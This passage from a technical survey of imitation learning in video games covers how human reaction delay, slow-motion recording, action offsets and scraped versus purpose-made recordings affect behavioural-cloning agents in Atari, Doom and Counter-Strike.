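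The best recent evidence on small differences in set-up comes from *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot that watches a small screen through a camera and moves an unmodified Atari joystick with motors. The game runs at 60 frames a second without pausing for the agent, which chooses a new action 15 times a second. The delay between a change on the screen and the movement of the joystick is about 165 milliseconds, or ten frames, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. That is roughly a person's reaction time.

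Javed and colleagues trained agents on six games for six hours each, then tested every policy on the robot it had learned on and on another robot of identical design. The policies did worse on the other robot in all six games, and the drop was largest in the games where timing mattered most. In *Pong*, the paddle moved towards the ball correctly but kept narrowly missing it.

This experiment changes only the equipment and keeps the policy and the game fixed, which is rare in comparisons between human datasets. Two copies of one robot surely differ less than a robot and a person's hands do. But these policies had learned by trial and error on one machine and may have adapted to its quirks more closely than a clone of human play would. In two of the games, performance improved again when Javed and colleagues let the agents continue to learn on the new robot.

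A larger change of equipment can lower scores far more. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, moved an agent from the simulator to a physical set-up with a camera and an emulated keyboard, and report a loss of 1160% relative to human-level performance. A loss above 100% is possible because agents in the simulator can score many times the human level. An agent trained directly on the physical set-up reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps. The move introduced camera noise, delay and a game that keeps running while the agent decides, so the 1160% loss can't be split between these causes.

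Delay alone is easier to study, since a few lines of code can delay an agent's actions in the ordinary emulator. Carmack reports that most older algorithms that learn without a model of the game still perform fairly well. Their scores fall quickly in *Breakout* and more slowly in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Many newer and more efficient algorithms fail because they predict what each action will do and assume that it takes effect immediately.

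Javed and colleagues suggest using their platform to compare policies trained on a few hours of human play with policies that learn on the robot. The platform would suit this comparison well because the person could use the same screen and joystick as the robot.

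## Atari and Doom: human reaction time and mismatched labels

Action labels in a human recording can be late even when the recording uses the agent's frame rate and controls, because people take time to react. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2020) reports that a person playing an Atari game needs about 250 to 300 milliseconds to see something and press a key. That is 15 to 18 frames at 60 frames a second.

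Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with *Breakout*. At frame 0 the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, so the player should move left. The player presses "left" 287 milliseconds later, at frame 17, and loses a life. The recording therefore contains 17 frames labelled "do nothing" in which the player should have moved left, followed by a frame labelled "left" in which moving left no longer helps, so a clone that fitted this data perfectly would also miss the ball.

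### What a clone learns from late labels

Suppose a player always responds to the frame from d frames ago. Write h(a | o′) for the probability that the player chooses action a in response to frame o′. Behavioural cloning fits the probability of each action given the current frame o, so with enough data it learns

π(a | o) = Σ P(o′ | o) h(a | o′)

The sum runs over all frames o′, and P(o′ | o) is the probability that o′ was on the screen d frames before o. The clone therefore learns the player's average response to earlier frames that could have led to the current one.

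For example, suppose that 60% of the time a particular *Breakout* frame appears, the ball was falling just before it and the player presses "left". The other 40% of the time, the ball was rising and the player does nothing. The clone will press "left" with probability 0.6 whenever that frame appears, although the player always knew what to do.

If only one earlier frame could have led to o, the sum has a single term and the clone copies the player exactly, including the delay. The errors come from ambiguity about which earlier frame led to o, so a network with a long enough memory should make fewer of them. But DQN's stack reaches back only 12 frames, and the clones in this section choose their actions from a single image.

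The number of wrong labels depends on how often the player changes buttons. Each time the situation calls for a new action, the recording still shows the old one for another d frames. A delay of 287 milliseconds mislabels 29% of the frames if the player changes buttons once a second, and about 10% if the player changes every three seconds. The mislabeled frames come just after something has happened, when the choice of action matters most in a game of reflexes.

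Researchers noticed the problem before deep learning. *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) reported that compensating for pilots' reaction times and anticipation of goals improved clones of people flying a simulated aircraft.

### Atari-HEAD: a game that waits for the player

We can remove the delay either while recording or afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove it while recording by pausing the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed. Four amateurs played 20 games they knew for a total of 117 hours, mostly in 15-minute sessions, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

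The pauses gave players as much time as they needed. In *Frostbite*, a player took 217 milliseconds to decide in one simple situation, and 1,158 milliseconds and several eye movements in a complicated one. In *Freeway* at full speed, a player who was watching one car was hit by another 205 milliseconds later, with no time to look at it and respond.

This method removes the mismatch between states and actions only when the player has stopped the game, although Zhang and colleagues write that it ensures a match at every step. The dataset has 7.9 million frames, or about 18.8 for each second of recording. Since the game never ran faster than 20 frames a second, players probably held a key down more than 90% of the time. The game kept running while they did, so a player who wanted to change direction was still late. At the slower speed, though, a delay of 287 milliseconds covers about six frames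 instead of 17, which reduces the mismatch by about two-thirds.

### Did slow play produce better scores?

The table compares the Atari-HEAD players with people who played at 60 frames a second. The full-speed average scores come from the human players in the original DQN experiments, and the full-speed best scores come from the demonstrations that Hester and colleagues recorded.

| Game | Full speed, average | Full speed, best | Atari-HEAD, average | Atari-HEAD, best in 15 minutes |
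|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 8,503 | 18,100 | 110,133 | 135,000 |
| *Breakout* | 31.8 | 79 | 439.7 | 554 |
| *Enduro* | 309.6 | 803 | 336.4 | 392 |
| *Freeway* | 29.6 | 32 | 31.1 | 33 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,367 | 34,900 | 38,715 | 46,000 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 15,693 | 55,021 | 28,031 | 36,061 |
| *Road Runner* | 7,845 | 20,200 | 78,655 | 99,400 |
| *Seaquest* | 20,182 | 101,120 | 52,774 | 64,710 |

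The Atari-HEAD average is higher than the full-speed average in all 18 games that have both. Atari-HEAD beats the best full-speed scores in seven of 14 games. The scores come from different players, so some of the differences must come from skill, but a fourteenfold improvement in *Breakout* is hard to explain without the slower game speed.

*Enduro* seems to be an exception. The slow players averaged 336, barely more than DQN's human players and far less than the 861 that another team reported at full speed. The time limit is a likely reason. The score in *Enduro* keeps growing as the player overtakes more cars, and a 15-minute session at 20 frames a second contains at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of the game at normal speed. One person who played slowly for two hours reached 4,886. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study with the same slow mode, reports a best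 score of 1,104. Slow play therefore doesn't seem to make people worse at *Enduro*, but the 15-minute scores can't show whether it makes them better.

The same limit probably lowers the scores in *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where two-hour sessions reached 585,570 and 93,721 points, respectively. Scores from sessions of equal wall-clock length are a poor way to compare players whose games run at different speeds.

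### Good demonstrations and poor clones

Zhang and colleagues then trained a clone for each game on the slow recordings. The supplement to *Atari-HEAD* (2019) also reports how often each clone predicted the player's action correctly, compared with always guessing the most common action. The table lists these figures alongside the scores of the clones that Hester and colleagues trained on their own demonstrations.

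| Game | Commonest action | Clone's accuracy | Clone's score | Score of the earlier clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 80.0% | 80.7% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| *Freeway* | 78.1% | 95.9% | 30.1 | 22.7 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 25.7% | 86.6% | 970 | 576 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 26.6% | 55.5% | 1,168 | 692 |
| *Road Runner* | 63.2% | 78.7% | 28,311 | 8,795 |
| *Seaquest* | 20.8% | 41.4% | 206 | 196 |

The new clones outscored the earlier ones in 13 of the 14 games that have results for both. Better-matched labels may have contributed, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the two projects also used different players and networks, and the new dataset was much larger.

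The delay was easiest to see in *Breakout*, and the slow players improved most there, yet the new clone did worse than the old one. The players it imitated averaged 440 points, while it averaged 1.3. It predicted their actions barely better than always guessing the most common one would have, so it had learned almost nothing about when to move the paddle.

The clone's input probably explains this. It received a single grey image, whereas Hester and colleagues' network received a stack of frames from which it could detect the ball's direction. When Zhang and colleagues added a second network that predicted where the player would look, the *Breakout* score rose to 16.1, although accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. They attribute such gains to the information in the player's gaze. But the gaze network received four consecutive frames, so it may also have passed on information about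 the ball's direction that the policy otherwise lacked.

The clone failed in a different way on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It predicted 87% of the players' actions but achieved only 2.5% of their score. The likely cause is policy-induced shift, where the clone's own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings. Accurate labels for the recorded situations can't help with that.

The *Enduro* clone scored more than its human demonstrators, at 418, but it could play for 108,000 frames, at least six times as long as the demonstrators had in a 15-minute session.

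### Moving the actions back in time

An action offset is meant to correct the labels after recording. An offset of k pairs each observation with the action the player took k frames later. If the player's delay were always exactly d frames, an offset of d would pair every action with the frame that prompted it, and cloning would recover h.

Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They tried offsets between −100 and +100 frames on three sets of recordings: the Atari Grand Challenge, which volunteers played in real time in their browsers; Atari-HEAD; and their own recordings of the 1993 shooter *Doom*. Negative offsets pair actions with even later frames, so they serve as a check. If the labels are wrong because of reaction delay, only positive offsets should help.

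Their network was similar to DQN's but received a single small colour image instead of a history of frames. In the Atari games, this image was merged from two successive frames. For every setting, they trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged the scores over at least 100 games for each saved network.

The *Doom* recordings came from three people and covered two scenarios. In Health Gathering, the player constantly loses health and must find medical kits in a maze. In Deathmatch, the player fights enemies in a room full of weapons. The software recorded 17.5 frames a second, and the agent acted at the same rate.

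Positive offsets helped on all three sets of recordings:

| Recordings | Best offset | Time in the game | Time for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Grand Challenge | 5 frames | 83 ms | 83 ms |
| Atari-HEAD | 2 frames | 33 ms | about 100 ms |
| *Doom* | 2 frames | 114 ms | 114 ms |

Kanervisto and colleagues give the offset for Atari-HEAD as two frames, or 33 milliseconds at the game's normal speed of 60 frames a second. They take the small value as a sign that slow play shortens the delay without removing it. However, the players saw at most 20 frames a second, so for them two frames lasted 100 milliseconds or more. The three results are much closer together when measured in the player's time. This fits the idea that slow play left people's reaction times unchanged and only reduced how far the game advanced before they reacted.

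On the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, the offset clearly improved performance in *Q\*bert*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Space Invaders*. On Atari-HEAD, the gains were smaller but consistent for *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Space Invaders*. Gains were slight in both *Doom* scenarios.

Offsets made little difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*, except that −100 and +100 lowered the score sharply. The clone scored 774 without an offset and 812 with the best one, a small difference given how much results varied between runs. Timing may matter little in this game because the player moves through corridors and can see each junction coming. In *Video Pinball*, the clone did best with no offset, but every version scored below random play, so the result provides little evidence about timing.

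These are the best average scores across all offsets and data subsets that Kanervisto and colleagues tried. In the last column, 0% is random play and 100% is the human average. For Atari, the human average covers only the best 5% of the volunteers' games.

| Game | Best data and offset | Random play | Human | Clone | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Grand Challenge, all games, +2 | 173 | 12,903 | 812 | 5% |
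| *Video Pinball* | Grand Challenge, top 5%, 0 | 22,622 | 34,880 | 21,715 | −7% |
| *Q\*bert* | Grand Challenge, top 5%, +5 | 163 | 23,464 | 9,692 | 41% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Grand Challenge, top 5%, +5 | 0.2 | 4,740 | 1,812 | 38% |
| *Space Invaders* | Atari-HEAD, +2 | 159 | 1,776 | 565 | 25% |
| *Doom*, Health Gathering | three players, +2 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 35% |
| *Doom*, Deathmatch | three players, +2 | 2.5 | 93.1 | 13.1 | 12% |

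The *Q\*bert* clone scored about twice as much as that of Hester and colleagues, and the *Montezuma's Revenge* clone about three times as much. Kanervisto and colleagues credit both the offset and better data, and the data clearly accounted for much of the improvement. In *Q\*bert*, keeping only the top 5% of games raised the clone from barely above random play to over 20% of the human score without any offset. The best offset then raised it to 41%.

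More data often made little difference. In *Space Invaders*, a clone trained on the two best games, about 20,000 frames, scored 193, while one trained on all four million frames scored 190. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a clone trained on just the two best games scored 515.

High-scoring play did not guarantee a good clone either. In Health Gathering, all three players got the highest possible score in every recorded game, but clones of the individual players had average scores ranging from 4 to 11.

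The study also covered six modern games, all of which kept running while the agent decided. The clones did worse in these games and clearly beat random play in only two. In *The Binding of Isaac: Rebirth*, the clone scored 463 points, against 288 for random play and 2,046 for people. In the driving game *BeamNG.drive*, it covered 477 metres, against 28 for random play and 3,525 for people. In *Super Hexagon*, where the player dodges incoming walls, the clone survived 4.6 seconds against a human average of 112.5. It moved in the correct direction but often stopped too early or too late. This looks like a timing error, but the study tested offsets only on Atari and *Doom*, so we can't tell how much of it an offset would have fixed.

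Kanervisto and colleagues recommend pairing recorded actions with observations from 100 milliseconds earlier. Converting that delay to frames requires knowing how fast the game ran for the player. At the game's normal speed, 100 milliseconds would be six frames, but on Atari-HEAD an offset of two frames worked best.

### Why is the best offset so short?

The best offsets are less than half the human reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds. Several things could explain the gap, but nobody has measured their contributions separately, so most of what follows is inference.

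Kanervisto and colleagues note that players can plan an action before the relevant frame appears and even carry it out too soon. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that players use memory and an internal model to predict what the game will do. Someone who watches a ball fall and times the paddle to meet it has an effective delay near zero. If a recording mixes planned actions with reactions, any single offset is a compromise between zero and 17 frames.

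An offset that is too long also does more harm than one that is too short. Suppose an enemy appears at frame 0, and on three occasions the player responds at frames 12, 15 and 20. With an offset of 12, the responses are matched to frames 0, 3 and 8, which all show the enemy. With an offset of 16, they are matched to frames −4, −1 and 4, and the first two don't show the enemy. When the delay varies, as it did in *Frostbite*, from 217 to 1,158 milliseconds, the best fixed offset should therefore be towards the short end of the range.

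Held keys also make the measured optimum less precise. While a player holds one direction for a second, most frames keep the same label under any small offset, so scores are less sensitive to the exact value. This doesn't by itself favour a short offset. Frame length limits precision too. In *Doom* one frame lasts 57 milliseconds, so an offset of two frames, or 114 milliseconds, can't be distinguished from a true optimum of, say, 130 milliseconds.

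The offset changes the clone's timing as well as its labels. The clone responds to the current frame immediately, so it acts k frames earlier than the person would have. Acting earlier helps when the person was reacting but hurts when they had planned ahead. If a player runs towards a gap and jumps at the edge, an offset of five frames teaches the clone to jump five frames before the edge. Kanervisto and colleagues chose the best offset by game score, which reflects any harm from acting early.

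Some of the benefit may come from weakening a false cue rather than from correcting for reaction time. In *Doom*, firing the plasma weapon produces a long blue flash, and a clone can learn to fire whenever it sees the flash, even though the flash is a result of firing. Kanervisto and colleagues discuss this as a separate problem, but a positive offset should also reduce it, because the offset pairs the start of each burst with frames from before the flash appeared.

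One could use the eye-tracking data in Atari-HEAD to separate reactions from planned actions, for example by measuring the time between a player's first look at an object and the next key change. An offset could then vary from one action to the next.

### Removing the delay or keeping it

After training on each action paired with an earlier observation, the agent can act at once, as in the Atari experiments, and so respond faster than the person did. Or it can delay each action by as long as the person did, which preserves the timing of the demonstrations.

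Lazzati and colleagues tested the waiting version on simulated robot tasks. On Libero-90, policies that acted on the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, while those that acted on an earlier one succeeded 94.0%. The human demonstrations ran at 20 steps a second, so the ten-step delay that best predicted people's actions was half a second, much longer than a simple reaction time.

Pauses account for part of this. In one task, people reached for a drawer handle, stopped for several steps, perhaps to check their grip, and then pulled. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, and a policy given only that image starts pulling at random times. Adding an observation from before the pause helps the policy time the pull.

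Waiting also helped on some tasks where earlier observations predicted people's actions no better than the current one. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation comes from a point where the agent has made fewer mistakes, so it looks more like the demonstrations. The 25-point gain therefore doesn't measure how much human reaction time hurts imitation. It also doesn't imply that Atari agents should wait, because a half-second delay is usually acceptable for a robot arm but not for a *Breakout* paddle.

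Real-time agents may have to wait anyway, because their networks need time to compute. In *ZETA*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for *Grand Theft Auto V* on about 4,000 hours of human play. They paired each frame with the player's controls from 200 to 400 milliseconds later, and during play the agent carries out its predictions in that same window. They did this to give the network time to choose its next action while the previous one was still running. But the shift is also in the right direction to correct for human reaction time, and the window includes the 250 to 300 milliseconds that a person needs to react. Lu and colleagues don't mention this benefit, but their labels probably match the player's actions to what prompted them better than unshifted labels would. The agent completed 20 hours of the game's main story.

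### Does slow play record the impossible?

Frame-by-frame play can produce behaviour that no person could manage in real time. This is a serious problem if the recordings are used to study ordinary players, but it matters little for training an ordinary Atari agent, because the emulator waits for the agent too. Letting the player stop the game brings their situation closer to the agent's and so removes a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to defend their scores as a fairer human baseline.

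The objection is stronger when the agent has to act in real time. A demonstrator who can stop the game at any frame can safely pass very close to an enemy. An agent that copies this with a control delay of 165 milliseconds, like the Atari-playing robot in the previous section, may not get away in time.

Slow play may also make actions harder to predict from a single frame. Zhang and colleagues noticed that players often held a key until they reached an intermediate goal, then released it and planned the next stretch. The action then depends on a plan made many frames earlier, which may not be apparent from the current frame. People also plan when playing in real time, but they can make longer plans when they have more than a second to think.

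The available scores don't show whether slow recordings train better clones than real-time ones. Kanervisto and colleagues trained the same network on both kinds of recording in three games. The slow recordings produced the best clone in *Space Invaders*, and the real-time recordings did in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the slow players had averaged 38,715 points, about eight times as many as the best volunteers, so much better play produced a worse clone. But the selected real-time data also contained almost twice as many frames and came from 92 games instead of 20. A clean test would record the same people at both speeds and train on equal amounts of data.

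### Alignment in recent gameplay data

Recent projects put a lot of work into aligning recorded inputs with video, which is a different problem from reaction time. For *Lumine* (2025), an agent for large 3D games, the programs that recorded the screen and the keyboard started at slightly different moments. The team discarded frames until the two recordings matched, then replayed the processed inputs in the game and compared the result with the original video. This is a good test of whether the file contains the right inputs at the right times, but it can't detect reaction delay, because a key press that the player made late is also late in the replay.

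Coarser time steps hide some of the delay. *Player-1* (2026) converts human inputs to steps of 200 milliseconds and turns key presses shorter than 100 milliseconds into taps. An offset of 100 milliseconds is only half a step, so many actions would keep the same label despite it, but a full reaction still takes longer than one step.

A scripted teacher avoids mismatched labels. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a program with access to the game's internal state predicts where the character will be after pending inputs take effect, and chooses its next action for that situation. The recorded action therefore matches the current observation. This only works in games where someone can write such a teacher.

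For videos without recorded inputs, researchers infer the keys with an inverse dynamics model. The model relies on an action's visible effects, so it needs a shift in the opposite direction, toward later frames. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) varied how far such a model could look ahead in six games. The model correctly identified 39% of keyboard inputs with no look-ahead, 49% with 50 milliseconds, 73% with 100, 77% with 150 and 74% with 200.

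The effects of some key presses take longer to appear or never do. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, found that their model missed a player braking in mid-air in the racing game *Trackmania*, because the brakes had no visible effect until the car landed. They suggest that inferred key presses could help correct a lag between the video and the keyboard log. But even a perfect inverse dynamics model recovers when the player pressed the key, so a policy trained on its labels still inherits the player's reaction delay.

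## Counter-Strike: scraped spectator recordings and purpose-made recordings

In the Atari and *Doom* recordings, software saved what the player pressed. Someone who records strangers on a public game server gets only the picture and some data about each character, and has to work out the key presses afterwards. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent on both kinds of recording. They started with 95 hours of strangers' play, then continued training (fine-tuning) on a few hours of play by one strong player whose set-up they had matched to the agent's.

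*Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* (*CS:GO*) is a first-person shooter from 2012. Players move with the keyboard, and turn and aim with the mouse. The agent receives the screen and chooses its inputs 16 times a second while the game keeps running. Pearce and Zhu used behavioural cloning because *CS:GO* has no programming interface for agents and runs too slowly for them to practise at scale. It runs at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics card, whereas *Doom* can run at 7,000 on a single processor core.

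The agent was tested in two modes. In aim training, the player stands still and shoots unarmed enemies who run towards them. In deathmatch, two teams fight, and players who die return at a random place. The player must find a way around the map, reload, and tell enemies from teammates. The opponents were either people or bots, the rule-based players built into the game.

### Scraping strangers' play

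A script joined official servers as a spectator and recorded the game from the view of whichever player was doing best at the time. It saved a screenshot 16 times a second, along with the player's position, velocity, viewing direction, weapon, ammunition and health. Pearce and Zhu later removed periods when the player stood still.

The 5.5 million frames contain 26,516 kills, or about 4.6 a minute, and 16,324 deaths. In Pearce and Zhu's tests, a player in the top 10% scored 4.3 kills a minute against human opponents. Selecting successful players and removing idle periods inflated the dataset's rate, but the demonstrations were clearly not weak.

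The saved data did not include the players' inputs, so Pearce and Zhu wrote an inverse dynamics model as a set of rules to recover them. Firing was easy to infer because it reduces ammunition. Movement keys were much harder, because a player who slows down may have released a key, switched to a heavier weapon, bumped into something or taken damage.

Timing caused further errors. The delays between a key press, its appearance in the data and its effect on the screen varied, so no single action offset could correct them. An error of one frame shifts an action by 62.5 milliseconds.

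Pearce and Zhu adjusted the rules until they worked in most situations they tried, but report no error rate. They could have measured one by applying the rules to the second set of recordings, for which they had logged the real key presses.

Rules like these also miss inputs that have no effect, such as pressing "jump" in mid-air or "fire" with an empty gun, because nothing in the character's data changes. The scraped labels therefore describe what the character did, which is not always what the player pressed.

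### What the strangers could see and do

The spectator's picture differs slightly from the player's. For example, it lacks the red bars that appear when a player takes damage. Pearce and Zhu removed several other differences by cropping the picture. They ran the game at 1024×768 pixels, kept a central area of 824×498 and shrank it to 280×150 for the agent.

The crop also removed the radar, clock, health and ammunition displays, which the players could use. The players could also hear the game. If a player turned round after hearing footsteps, the recording shows a turn with no visible cause, much like the choices of the teacher who knew which door to open.

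The players in the scraped recordings also had more controls than the agent, which can move, jump, reload, fire and turn, but cannot crouch, walk quietly, switch weapons, open doors or zoom. For about 20% of the recorded time, players held sniper rifles, which are designed for use with the zoom.

Pearce and Zhu found that much of this material did not help an agent that always carries an AK-47 rifle. Before fine-tuning, an agent trained on all the scraped data scored 1.61 kills a minute against medium bots. One trained only on AK-47 play scored 1.68 with little more than a quarter of the data, and adding play with a similar rifle, the M4A1, raised the score to 2.16. They attribute the difference to style, since snipers move less and aim differently. The missing zoom button may also have contributed.

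### Recording a player under the agent's conditions

For the second set of recordings, Pearce and Zhu changed the player's set-up to resemble the agent's:

| | Scraped recordings | Purpose-made recordings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 95 hours | 3.3 hours of deathmatch, 45 minutes of aim training | – |
| Player | many, chosen by current score | one, in the top 10% | – |
| Keys and clicks | inferred by rules | logged | chosen 16 times a second |
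| Mouse movement | inferred from the game's data | inferred from the game's data | chosen from a fixed grid |
| Available actions | all | the agent's only | the agent's only |
| Sound and radar | available | muted and covered | none |
| Red damage bars | missing from the picture | shown | shown |
| Game speed | normal | normal or half | normal |

These restrictions prevented the player from demonstrating things the agent cannot do or reacting to things it cannot perceive, but the player still saw the whole screen at full resolution. The agent sees a crop covering about half of the screen's area, shrunk roughly threefold in each direction. An enemy three pixels wide on the player's screen is one pixel wide for the agent, so some of the recorded shots may have been at targets the agent could barely see.

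For some of the games against bots, Pearce and Zhu ran the game at half speed and halved the capture rate, so the recording still has 16 frames per second of game time. A reaction delay of 250 milliseconds then covers two frames instead of four. This is a milder version of Atari-HEAD's slow play, and it only works offline because players can't slow down a public server.

### Why even the careful recordings infer the mouse

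Logging the mouse was harder than logging keys. *CS:GO* reads the pointer's position and resets it to the centre many times a second, at irregular intervals. If the mouse moves 30 units to the right during one frame and the game resets the pointer after the first 20, a program that checks only at the end of the frame finds the pointer 10 units from the centre and misses two-thirds of the turn. Pearce and Zhu therefore inferred mouse movements from the game's own data in both sets of recordings, so the labels they call "clean" are direct logs only for keys and clicks.

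Players choose their own mouse sensitivity, so the same hand movement turns one player's view further than another's. One advantage of inferring labels from how far the view turned is that they can be compared across players without knowing each player's sensitivity, which raw mouse logs would require.

### From mouse movements to a grid

Pearce and Zhu first trained the network to predict mouse movement as a continuous number by minimising the squared error. When there were two ways to go, the agent aimed between them. Suppose that at some corner half the players move the mouse 100 units left and the other half 100 units right. If the network predicts m, its expected error is

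½(m + 100)² + ½(m − 100)² = m² + 10,000

This is smallest at m = 0, so the best prediction sends the agent straight ahead into the wall, which no player did.

They solved this by having the network choose among fixed movements. It assigns a probability to each of 19 horizontal movements, from −300 to 300, and each of 13 vertical ones, from −50 to 50. At the corner, it can give nearly half the probability to turning left, nearly half to turning right, and almost none to going straight.

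The options are closer together near the centre (0, 2, 4 and 10 units) than at the horizontal edge (200 and 300). Small movements matter most for aiming and are the most common in human play. A large turn can be up to 50 units off, but the agent can correct it on the next frame. A finer grid would reduce these errors but need more data, because each option would appear less often.

Predicting each action separately keeps the output small but discards information about which actions occur together. For example, a player behind cover might either step left and reload or stand still and fire. The network learns only how common each of these four actions is, so it could step left and fire. Pearce and Zhu acknowledge this problem and report that the simplification worked well enough.

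The agent takes the most probable option for movement keys and mouse movements, because choosing them at random according to their probabilities made it jerky. It does choose at random, according to the probabilities, whether to fire, jump or reload. The probabilities of these actions rarely exceed one half on any given frame, so the agent would almost never take them if it always chose the most probable option.

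### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table shows average kills per minute. The agents' deathmatch scores come from eight games of ten minutes each.

| | Aim training | Easy bots | Medium bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, scraped recordings only | 4.31 | 3.47 | 2.23 | 0.68 |
| Agent, after fine-tuning | 26.86 | 5.06 | 3.72 | 1.43 |
| Built-in bot | – | 2.11 | 2.41 | – |
| Person who rarely plays games | 14.32 | 4.25 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
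| Casual player | 26.21 | 4.20 | 3.51 | 1.64 |
| Strong player | 33.21 | 14.00 | 7.80 | 4.27 |

Against people, fine-tuning raised the agent from about the level of someone who rarely plays games to nearly that of a casual player. Its kills per death rose from 0.22 to 0.59. The strong player still killed three times as many opponents per minute as the agent did.

Pearce and Zhu describe the improvement in deathmatch as about 45%, but that figure matches only the results against easy bots. The gain was 67% against medium bots and 110% against people.

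The human scores are rough reference points. Each comes from one person who played for ten minutes, or five in aim training. The players saw the game at 1920×1080, about 50 times as many pixels as the agent received.

Because fine-tuning taught the agent a new task, the sixfold gain in aim training is weak evidence about the quality of the scraped labels. The scraped recordings showed deathmatch games, so the first agent had never seen the aim-training map or enemies that run straight at the player.

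The gain in deathmatch is more informative. Pearce and Zhu trained ten versions of the agent, which differed in network design and in the scraped recordings they used. Fine-tuning raised every version's score against medium bots, by between 47% and 87%.

### How much is a scraped hour worth?

Pearce and Zhu also trained agents on one, two or three hours of the purpose-made deathmatch recordings, without the scraped ones. They extrapolated from these results to estimate that an agent would need about 20 purpose-made hours to match one trained on the scraped data and two purpose-made hours.

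On this estimate, 95 hours of scraped recordings were as useful as about 18 hours of purpose-made ones, a ratio of roughly five to one. The figure is uncertain because it extrapolates a curve from three hours to 20. It also uses the agent trained on all the scraped data, and Pearce and Zhu expect that their better versions of the agent would have made the scraped recordings look more useful.

Even at five to one, scraping takes little human effort because the script could run for days without supervision. Purpose-made recordings require someone to play, and Pearce and Zhu note that playing repetitive modes at low resolution is not fun. The scraped data also cover more situations, including mistakes and recoveries that one expert would seldom demonstrate in three hours.

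### What caused the improvement?

The second set of recordings had better labels, but it also showed the player's own screen instead of the spectator's. It came from one person with one style, who used only the controls available to the agent. Because all of these changed at once, we can't determine from the scores how much each contributed.

Fine-tuning shifted the agent's style away from the strangers' and toward the strong player's. Pearce and Zhu measured this by comparing where players and agents spent their time on the map, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. The agent trained on all the scraped data was 0.45 from the strangers' distribution and 0.53 from the strong player's. After fine-tuning, those distances were 0.94 and 0.35. The built-in bots, at 0.62, were closer to the strangers' distribution than the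 fine-tuned agent was.

This supports Pearce and Zhu's explanation that the agent benefits from settling on one skilled way of playing. Skill alone is a less convincing explanation because the strangers' kill rate was as high as the strong player's.

The strangers had also played only against people, while the strong player's recordings included games against bots, so some of the gain against bots may come from familiarity with them. A little relevant data can help even when the recording method stays the same. On three unfamiliar maps, the fine-tuned agent scored between 0.19 and 0.46 kills a minute, and ten more minutes of the strong player's recordings on each map raised this to between 0.71 and 1.04.

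A controlled comparison would need only two computers. One would log the strong player's inputs and screen, while the other recorded the same game as a spectator and used the rules to infer the inputs. Both recordings would contain the same play, so any difference between agents trained on them would come from the labels or the images. Training another agent on the spectator's images with the logged inputs would separate those two causes.

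### Habits learned from the equipment

Some of the agent's behaviour reflects the equipment that people used. The agent sometimes pauses halfway through a turn, as if its mouse had reached the edge of the mouse pad. A person at the edge has to lift the mouse and put it down again before turning further, so the recording shows a few frames with no mouse movement in the middle of the turn. The agent has no mouse pad, but the training objective does not distinguish a pause that helps the player from one forced by a desk.

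Pearce and Zhu wanted an opponent that people would enjoy playing against, and they list this pause among the agent's humanlike traits. It would be a fault in an agent meant to win, because it only wastes time.

The agent also rarely reacts to the red damage bars, which Pearce and Zhu think is because the scraped recordings don't show them. The bars appeared in the fine-tuning data, but three hours of examples were apparently too few to teach the agent what they meant.

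Other weaknesses are harder to trace to the recordings. The agent's vertical aim is poor, perhaps because people make few large vertical movements. It also loses track of enemies who go behind cover, which probably has more to do with its memory than with how the data was recorded.

### Later work with the same recordings

Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, trained new agents on the 45 minutes of aim training alone. Their best agent scored 17.4 kills a minute, more than the person who rarely plays games but well below the 26.9 that Pearce and Zhu achieved by also using the scraped recordings. This gap doesn't show how much the scraped data helped, because the networks also differed and the newer ones were trained to predict mouse movement as a continuous number, using squared error.

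Schäfer and colleagues found a large benefit from image augmentation, which meant randomly varying the colours of the training pictures and slightly rotating, stretching and shifting them. This improved all six of the image networks trained from scratch and raised the best one's score from 0.4 to 17.4. Pearce and Zhu had varied only brightness and contrast, reasoning that moving the picture would make the mouse labels wrong. However, a shift of at most two pixels in 128 makes the labels only slightly wrong, and the agent may gain more from practising with slightly altered views than it loses from the label errors.

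In these tests, Schäfer and colleagues slowed the game down so that their networks could make 16 decisions per second of game time. Pearce and Zhu had also slowed the game down, but for the human player.

Other researchers have used the scraped recordings to train world models, which predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's input. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) describes one trained on 87 of the 95 hours and tested on the other eight. *Vid2World* (2025) describes another tested on the same eight hours. People can play inside the first model with a keyboard and mouse, but it wrongly lets them jump again in mid-air.

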